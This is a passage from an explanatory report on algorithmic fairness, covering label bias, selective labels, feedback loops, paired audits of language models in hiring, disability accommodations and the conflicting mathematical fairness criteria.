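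The best-known figure from the study is that fixing the problem would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. It actually comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap relied on patients' actual health that year, which a model can only predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on three different targets, the change was smaller but still large:

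| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

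The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. They planned to add the change to a later version.

A hospital that has only cost data for its target can still select patients better by removing some inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) tests a model that keeps future cost as the target but drops past costs and demographic variables from the inputs. On a synthetic version of the hospital's data, this smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients, at every programme size.

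Extra information normally improves a prediction, but it can worsen one when a model is trained on a proxy for the outcome of interest. Courts, for example, use arrests as a measure of crime. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed district. That person probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there is more likely to end in an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If the district itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime.

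### A choice of target in tax audits

Changing the target can even reverse a disparity. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not record race. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The main program for choosing which of them to audit looks for people who claimed too much credit. In a simulation with the same number of audits, the disparity among these claimants reversed when the target was the largest total underreporting of tax instead.

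| How the IRS selects credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and those errors inflate the credit. But the largest sums came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The choice of target explains only part of the gap in audit rates. A perfect forecast of credit overclaims would lead to audits of 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others. The actual gap is wider, so prediction errors probably add to it.

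Both of these targets concern money that people owe, so neither is a faulty measurement in the way that medical costs are. The IRS has to decide which kind of error to pursue, and Congress does not require it to prioritize errors in credits.

### Targets set by human judgement

For some decisions, the only available target is a past judgement of the applicant. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how unfair judgements affect a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then distorted the scores, adding b points on average to each man's score and subtracting b from each woman's.

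They trained models on the distorted scores, without a gender column. The inputs were mainly embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, here from CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters. To measure bias, the researchers rewrote each application with male and with female names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions. The advantage to men follows a simple formula:

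advantage to men = advantage with undistorted scores + 2b × change in the probability of being male

The last term is how much the rewriting changes the probability, estimated from the embeddings, that the applicant is a man. It was 0.91, because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. With undistorted scores, the model slightly favoured women, by 0.64 points. If b is 1, the advantage to men is −0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points. If b is 2.5, a programme that admitted the top fifth would take almost no women. The average correct score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women.

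The models that predicted the distorted scores best were worse at predicting the correct ones. A real university has only the scores its staff gave, so if it compared models by how well they predicted those scores, it would choose the wrong model.

Comparing accuracy between groups has the same weakness. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable for a job, but past managers marked all 50 of those men and only 30 of those women as suitable. A model that reproduces those marks exactly is 100% accurate and has a false positive rate of zero for both sexes. Yet it misses 20 suitable women and no suitable men. The selection rates differ, at 50% for men and 30% for women, but the company can reply that fewer women were suitable according to its data. Ragnedda and Ruiu say that the health-care score was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and they want auditors to ask who chose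 the target and what the alternatives were.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even with a good target, the data has gaps if an organisation learns the outcome only for some people, as Leyla's bank does with repayment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls such outcomes selective labels. They also occur in hiring, medical diagnosis, child welfare and financial auditing, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

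Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of each would repay. The bank lends to 80 men, of whom 72 repay, and to 40 women, of whom 38 repay. Of the applicants who would repay, 90% of the men but only 48% of the women got a loan. An auditor who has only the bank's records can't find this gap. The records show repayment only for people who got loans, so the same calculation gives 100% for both sexes.

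*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure fairness only among accepted people, and suggests predicting the missing outcomes. That helps if the accepted borrowers resemble the refused ones, but the auditor doesn't know whether they do. The auditor can calculate selection rates without any outcomes, and here they are 80% and 40%.

Retraining on accepted cases may not reveal the mistake either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a range of models accept only one type of applicant. Those applicants all turn out well, so the new data never contradict the models.

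A common statistical correction for the missing outcomes of refused people gives extra weight to accepted people who resemble them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if loan officers rejected everyone with a long gap in employment, the data contain no borrowers with such a gap to weight more heavily. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes. This is sensible when the experts agree because of what they know, but harmful when they share a prejudice.

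*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses disagreement between decision-makers. A strict loan officer may refuse somebody whom a lenient colleague would have approved, so comparing officers who handle similar cases gives some information about borderline applicants, but not about people whom every officer refuses.

### Feedback between inspections and records

Fraud data also have selective labels, because inspectors find errors only in the files they open. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) argues that public agencies train fraud models on old enforcement records in which poor people and minorities are overrepresented because officials watched them more closely. If officials then use the model to decide whom to watch, the imbalance can sustain itself.

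In this example, 10% of benefit claims in each of two districts, A and B, contain a serious error. An agency has inspected 120 claims in A and 80 in B, so it has 12 recorded cases from A and 8 from B. It now carries out 100 inspections per round. One rule divides them in proportion to recorded cases, and another sends every inspector to the district with more cases. The table shows the average result under each rule.

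| Round | Proportional rule: inspections | Total cases | A's share | Highest-record rule: inspections | Total cases | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A 12, B 8 | 60% | | A 12, B 8 | 60% |
| 1 | A 60, B 40 | A 18, B 12 | 60% | A 100, B 0 | A 22, B 8 | 73% |
| 2 | A 60, B 40 | A 24, B 16 | 60% | A 100, B 0 | A 32, B 8 | 80% |
| 3 | A 60, B 40 | A 30, B 20 | 60% | A 100, B 0 | A 42, B 8 | 84% |

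The proportional rule preserves the initial imbalance, and the other rule increases it. The agency doesn't discover under either rule that the districts are the same. It could have discovered this at the start by dividing cases by inspections, which gives 10% for both, but many systems keep only the count of cases.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the proportional rule mathematically. When the true crime rates are equal, each district's share of patrols varies by chance and settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the rule eventually sends all patrols to the district with the higher rate. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, one of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes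 that residents reported weakened the effect but did not remove it, even on the generous assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

They also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the prediction software. The agency discards a percentage of each district's new cases equal to that district's share of inspections. In round 1 of the proportional rule, it would discard 60% of the 6 new cases in A and 40% of the 4 in B, leaving 2.4 in each. The method can't work under the highest-record rule, because nobody inspects B.

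### Telling the faults apart

Label bias can make a model as unfair as a shortage of training cases from a minority, which analysts often blame for unfair results. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two by deliberately damaging training data and testing the models on undamaged data. In the Adult census data, a model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. Deleting every woman from the training data widened the gap to 21 points. Mislabelling one in five high-earning women as low earners also widened it to 21 points, and mislabelling all of them widened it to 55.

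In most of the other datasets, deleting the disadvantaged group changed little. Once a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, including it often widened the gap slightly compared with leaving it out, though most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Strong proxies make label bias worse because they let a model identify the group and score it lower. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating these results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from minorities to test models before using it to train them.

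These experiments needed labels that the researchers could treat as correct, and detection is much less certain without them. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in the disadvantaged group, but this measure barely changed on one dataset and cannot distinguish faulty labels from real differences between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar limit for images, including medical ones. Its audit works for moderate bias and gives warning signs rather than estimates of how many labels are wrong.

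Choosing among several recorded targets is easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in September 2025, reanalyzed the health-cost data and found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of three targets. A bank that has recorded only missed payments can't make this kind of comparison because it has no other target.

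Missing inputs can also have effects that look like those of biased labels. An internal hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and most people blamed biased hiring records. Isley and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen with fair records if the inputs leave out something relevant to the job that is correlated with gender. This is probably why their own model favoured women when they trained it on undistorted scores.

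### Remedies and their costs

Choosing a better target is the most direct remedy, but it can make the work more expensive. Auditing a tax credit claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that switching the target to total underreporting would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93% and the overall cost nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the added cost, but with its present staff the agency would probably have to do fewer audits.

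When old judgements skew the data, an organisation can have people judge the cases again, preferably with better instructions. This is slow, and the new judges may have the same prejudices. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of cases, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to test which inputs help.

Isley and colleagues kept the distorted scores and changed the inputs. They worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model grade each application on them. The advantage to men almost disappeared, and the admitted classes had more women and higher correct scores than those from the other methods. Writing the criteria took long discussions with staff. The method also fails to protect the quality of the class when the bias concerns one of the criteria. When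 the researchers simulated judges who favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, quality fell as the bias grew.

Random inspection provides outcomes that are missing from selectively labeled data. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to estimate what other selection rules would find. But examiners go through each return almost line by line, and many of the people they examine have done nothing wrong. Employers can similarly interview some applicants they would normally pass over. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a CV-screening algorithm built to explore in this way.

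For Leyla's bank, the equivalent is to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose a default costs it €4,500 on average. Its 20% threshold implies that it earns about €1,125 on each repaid loan. To measure the default rate of applicants with scores around 25% to within five percentage points, it would need to grant about 300 loans. If the scores are right, 75 of those borrowers will default, which will harm them too, and the bank will lose about €84,000 overall. If only 15% default, it will earn about €84,000 and learn that it has been turning away profitable customers.

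## Gender, ethnicity and disability in text, speech and test performance

A bank can delete a column from its loan data, but an employer that gives whole CVs to a language model can't remove gender and ethnicity this way, because clues to both are scattered through the text. A recorded interview adds the applicant's voice and face, and a timed test can reveal a disability that slows the applicant down.

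### Where the signals are

Some employers remove names from CVs because they are the most obvious sign of gender and ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether CVs without names still reveal both. They generated 100 CVs for real job adverts in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, such as a robotics club, baking or volunteering at a mosque. Language models identified both attributes almost perfectly. With only the languages left, one model still scored about 0.97 for ethnicity, where 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed these too. The clues to gender were the activities, volunteering and hobbies, each of which made the guesses more accurate.

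Even if an employer also deleted languages from CVs, models could often infer an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave 620 Australian CVs an identical line about speaking English and varied only the sentences about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cue was explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when it was subtle. Education is another clue. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, signalled race by adding the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or of a mainly white one, such as Georgetown.

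Wording can reveal an applicant's gender even when a CV mentions nothing personal. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models. Even after the CVs were anonymised and reworded to be gender-neutral, gender was easy to recover from a few word choices, including the neutral noun *Fachkraft* (skilled worker). Ethnicity was not easy to recover. An applicant who has a chatbot draft her CV may therefore reveal her gender through the chatbot's word choices.

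Dialect can reveal ethnicity in letters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs when the text was in African American English. Most newer studies vary names instead, and their results may not hold for dialect.

Software that scores recorded interviews often turns speech into text first, so transcription errors can lower an applicant's score. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems did ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and got about half of their words wrong. It also cites research that found more errors for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. In video, headscarves and objects in the background can change the personality scores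 that software assigns, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

Disability often shows in what is missing, like the fourteen months in Leyla Demir's work history. A lawsuit that Curl (2026) describes in *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* makes a similar claim about people already in work. The plaintiffs argue that Meta's software gave lower scores to staff on protected leave because it had less activity to measure. Gaze is another signal. Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, whom the ACLU (2026) quotes, says that employers routinely reject qualified autistic people for things like not making eye contact, and a tool that scored gaze would do the same. Tests of processing speed may pick up any condition or medication that slows a person's reactions. (The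 games that the firm pymetrics uses to screen applicants measure processing speed among other traits, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found racial disparities in their results.)

### The paired test

Researchers test whether a signal affects decisions by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that signal and comparing the responses. They first used this paired test on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

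In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real US job adverts, they built four profiles, each with an education and work history suited to the area and industry. They made two copies of every profile and gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name of the same gender. They submitted each copy separately, with the same instruction telling the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

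The gap comes only from pairs whose two copies get different answers. With GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, only the copy with the white name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the copy with the Black name did in 443.

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 pairs = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, each side would very probably get between 660 and 735 of the 1,396 split pairs. Pairs for the same advert resemble each other, which can make a result look more certain than it is, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with each advert as a single unit and reached the same conclusion.

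The test depends on the model interpreting the signal as intended. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the ethnicity signalled by each CV. The models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap between "Black" and "white" CVs in such a study may therefore be a gap between CVs with a recognisable ethnicity and CVs without one.

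The test also assumes that the model treats the application as real. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed five models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the models called it a test of fairness or bias. When asked to rank such applications, they always ranked them equally, but they did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore made the name comparison less obvious by using applications of varying quality, and rotated the names so that each group had equally strong applications overall.

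The main weakness is that a name carries other information. First names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest age, and many also suggest how well-off or educated a person's parents were. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that a Hispanic name may also suggest that the person was born abroad. If a model marks down "Jamal", the cause could be race, class or both.

One remedy is to choose names that people rate alike in other respects. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, started with 533 full names that survey respondents had rated. It kept 84 whose race was clear and whose ratings were complete, then picked the 40 closest to average on perceived competence and hard work, five for each combination of race and gender. The average competence ratings of the four racial groups then differed by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. But such matching can exclude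 names that people rate as less competent because they sound Black, and the test then understates real discrimination.

A paired test holds qualifications equal, so it can't detect a rule that disadvantages a group through qualifications its members are less likely to have. Leyla's bank would pass a test that changed only her name and still refuse her because of the gap.

### What the tests have found

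Early studies of CV screening differed on who benefits. Some found that language models favoured white applicants, while one study of about 361,000 CVs found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men. Results from newer, larger studies still conflict.

| Study | Models and material | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, real CVs | Interview, yes or no | Little bias with simple prompts; up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants with realistic ones |
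| Tan and colleagues | 18 models, 4,100 CVs | Scores and one-to-one choices | Chinese and Caucasian applicants ranked highest, Malay and Indian applicants lowest |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each | Phone interview, yes or no | 2023 model favoured white names by 2.1 points; later ones showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Chen and Xiao | 9 open models, 620 CVs | Scores and shortlisting | No detectable effect of ethnic background |
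| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 newer models, 40,726 requests | Ratings, decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models, 2,484 CVs | Salary estimate | 1.0% to 2.8% more for male versions |

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, whereas ten of the twelve other models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers think that developers' later alignment efforts overcorrected at first. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. OpenAI's newest model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap for either race or gender. Earlier work cited in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that seven of ten models were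 biased against men in at least one industry.

Which gender a model favours can depend on the question. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points in the yes-or-no test, but a DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' study gave men salaries 2.0% to 2.3% higher. The male and female CVs in that study differed in names, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A further experiment with 300 CVs varied the descriptions separately from the names and pronouns, with four models playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, and the male names and pronouns did so in four. A woman could therefore avoid only part of this penalty by describing herself differently.

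Adding realistic details can also increase bias. In Karvonen and Marks's simple set-up, the open models they tested had gaps of less than about two points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With text from Meta's page, one Mistral model's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. The researchers suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were the cause, but the bias was about as large without them. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates could have a similar effect to adding company details.

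This makes Vohra and Ravikiran's null result less reassuring, because their prompts were minimal. For such prompts, their evidence is fairly strong. With 36 comparisons, about two would look significant by chance, so they used a stricter standard, and none met it. On a five-point scale, hiring applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher, which fell short of the standard. In all three fields, they could rule out a rating gap as large as the 0.09 points that *FairFund-Bench* had reported for charitable aid. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one in *FairFund-Bench* only in hiring, so a small penalty in lending remains possible.

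Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. Chen and Xiao asked models to choose between two CVs and did not allow ties. This produced an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, far below the US four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of cases and the disparity disappeared. The models had mostly been picking whichever CV came first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found strong order effects. It compared CVs with male and female Indian names and found no overall difference in scores, though scores may differ for particular combinations of model and job.

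Tan and colleagues allowed ties and swapped the positions of the CVs, so order does not explain the Singapore results. In their scoring test, a group's CV got the top score for about 30% of jobs on average, and the best and worst groups were about six percentage points apart. Some of the added activities might be relevant to a job, as a robotics club is for an engineer, but the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they checked when only the stated language differed. Chen and Xiao's null result is weaker evidence about shortlisting than it appears, because most of their models shortlisted everybody. Their scores are more informative and rule out any common ethnic effect above 0.13 points out of 100. So their models had high proxy capacity, meaning they could recover ethnicity well, but little or no proxy use.

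Bias can also enter before the final decision. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts hardly changed, but the evaluative language sometimes did, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the changes helped and harmed each group about equally often. An audit that looks only at average gaps would miss this instability, even though it can harm individual applicants.

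### Written reasons, instructions and changes inside the model

Many hiring tools can write an explanation of each recommendation, but these explanations may not reveal when race or gender affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations in conditions where the decisions were biased, both by keyword and with another language model, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

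Keita and colleagues looked for subtler signs of bias, such as warm adjectives for women and assertive ones for men. The adjectives followed the descriptions already in the CV. Changing only the name and pronouns had a detectable effect on them in only one of 16 comparisons, even though the same change affected the salary for some models. Asking for reasons does not reliably make decisions fairer either. In Tan and colleagues' study, it slightly increased the average gap between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 in one-to-one choices, but some models improved and others got worse.

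Employers can also instruct a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and found that they worked in the simple set-up but not in the realistic one. All the results in their study, including the 11-point gap, come from prompts that contained one of these instructions.

Their alternative is to change the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers fed in texts about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference (after some rescaling) gives a direction that corresponds to race. During later decisions, they move every activation to the midpoint between the groups along this direction:

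new activation = old activation − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

Suppose texts about white people average 6 along this direction and texts about Black people average 2. The midpoint is 4, so applications at 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4. Their components at right angles to the direction don't change. The same procedure applies to gender.

This change reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every scenario and usually below one. It also reduced bias from college affiliations, even though the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models had been using the colleges as signals of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three of the models, but by 3.7 in the fourth. An employer who rents a commercial model normally can't edit its activations and has to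 rely on the developer. The study also covered only Black and white applicants, and men and women. Disability would be harder to address this way, since deafness, autism and chronic pain are unlikely to share one direction.

### Disability and individual adjustments

Hiring discrimination against disabled people has been studied less than discrimination by race or gender. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments with human employers, in which discrimination against disabled applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. They also describe a 2024 study by Kate Glazko and colleagues, in which adding disability-related awards to a CV lowered its ranking by GPT-4. A version of the model customised with principles of inclusion showed less bias.

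Applicants often try to avoid this by not disclosing a disability, but that may not protect them. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave language models candidates for jobs such as cashier and software developer who differed only in what they disclosed about disability. The models consistently favored candidates who stated that they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. The simplest remedy is to withhold the answer from the model, but this doesn't help when a disability affects an applicant's voice or response time.

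Non-disclosure also leaves auditors with little data, and that data combines very different conditions. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are disabled. A video-interview tool selects 20% of the disabled applicants and 20% of the others, so the impact ratio is 1. Four of the disabled applicants are deaf, and the tool rejects all four because it garbles their answers. An auditor can't see this in the overall figures, and separate figures for deaf applicants would hardly help, because a tool that handled their answers correctly and selected them at the same 20% rate would still reject all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

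Paired tests are difficult here too. A researcher can mention a disability on a written CV, but nobody can record the same answer with and without a deaf accent and keep the rest of the voice the same. For a timed test, it is more useful to have disabled people try it and see what goes wrong.

The law requires more than equal selection rates. British employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) similarly requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations. Suppose an online test gives everyone ten minutes for 20 questions. A blind applicant needs 45 seconds per question because software reads each one aloud. She reaches 13 questions, gets them all right and scores 65%. With fifteen minutes she could have answered all 20. An employer could equalise selection rates by adding points to every disabled applicant's score,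 but this would still misjudge her. It would also give extra points to a wheelchair user who needed no help with the test but can't get into the building for the interview.

The ACLU's March 2025 complaint shows how such an adjustment can fail. It concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the software company Intuit for five tax seasons and helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates. According to the complaint, Intuit already had reason to know that speech software worked badly for her, because an earlier system had misheard her and reported that she was departing from her script with customers. In 2023 she warned colleagues that HireVue's video-interview platform might exclude disabled applicants.

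The next year she applied for a promotion, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to use her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback to "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that the platform probably scored her lower because of her speech, and that Intuit broke the law by not providing the captions.

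Both companies deny this. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the argument about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions could still hold, because an interview scored by a person can also be inaccessible.

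Some tests may measure a disability more directly. In October 2026 the ACLU filed a complaint in California about Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Extra time would probably not help. An employer might instead have to skip the test for an autistic applicant, or stop using it if the job does not depend on reading faces.

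Adjustments also usually depend on the applicant asking for them, which means disclosing her disability to the organisation that is judging her and knowing in advance what the test involves. According to the complaint, Intuit's invitation gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations. D.K. knew how to ask because she already worked there. Even so, she feared that asking Intuit to waive the video interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask.

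## What comparing groups can and cannot show

A paired test can show whether a name or a hobby changes a decision, but not whether a whole group fares worse. To find that out, auditors compare rates between groups. However, a system that treats two groups equally by one measure usually treats them unequally by another.

Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, then lends to all of them to learn who repays. As before, the model "flags" the people it would have refused.

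| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 500 | 200 |
| Repaid | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged and defaulted | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but repaid | 75 | 30 |
| Selection rate (flagged / everyone) | 37.5% | 15% |
| True positive rate (flagged defaulters / all defaulters) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (flagged repayers / all repayers) | 15% | 3.75% |
| False discovery rate (flagged repayers / all flagged) | 20% | 20% |

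### The main criteria

Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call statistical parity, require the model to flag the same share of each group. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "among":

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The bank's model fails this criterion because it refuses 37.5% of group A and 15% of group B. The criterion protects a group's access to loans or jobs. It uses no records of who repaid, so biased records can't distort it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. But the criterion does not depend on which members of each group the model flags, so the bank could pass by refusing another 225 people from group B at random.

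Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the model to flag the same share of each group's repayers and the same share of its defaulters:

P(flagged | repaid, group A) = P(flagged | repaid, group B)

P(flagged | defaulted, group A) = P(flagged | defaulted, group B)

The bank's model flags 60% of defaulters in both groups, but it flags repayers in group A four times as often as repayers in group B. Requiring equal treatment of repayers across groups protects people who would have repaid. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that these people have done nothing to deserve higher scores than their counterparts in the other group. Chouldechova shows how the gap can lead to unequal harm. If a mistaken refusal costs a repayer €600 in more expensive credit elsewhere, repayers lose an average of €90 each in group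 A and €22.50 in group B.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(default | score s, group A) = P(default | score s, group B), for every score s

Without calibration, a score of 25% could mean a true risk of 35% in one group and 15% in the other. Loan officers would then have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain. A related criterion, predictive parity, applies only to people above the threshold and requires equal false discovery rates across groups. The bank's model meets it because 80% of its flags are correct in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity if flagged people in one group mostly score just above the threshold and those in the other score much higher.

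An organisation has to decide which of these matters most for its purpose, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova links the rates in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate and TPR is the true positive rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision, which equals one minus the false discovery rate.

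The equation comes from counting. Among N people, Np default, and the model correctly flags Np × TPR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who repaid gives the false positive rate. For the bank:

group A: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.6 = 15%

group B: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.6 = 3.75%

These two lines differ only in their base rates. The bank could raise group B's false positive rate to 15% by flagging 120 of the group's repayers instead of 30, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct. It would also refuse another 90 reliable borrowers without helping anyone in group A.

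Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. The model then flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate, so its flags are useless for predicting default.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score estimating a probability can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human estimates as well as a computer's. For yes-or-no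 flags, Chouldechova's equation allows one more exception. A model that flags only people who are certain to default has a PPV of 1 and no false positives in either group, so it can also miss the same share of defaulters in each.

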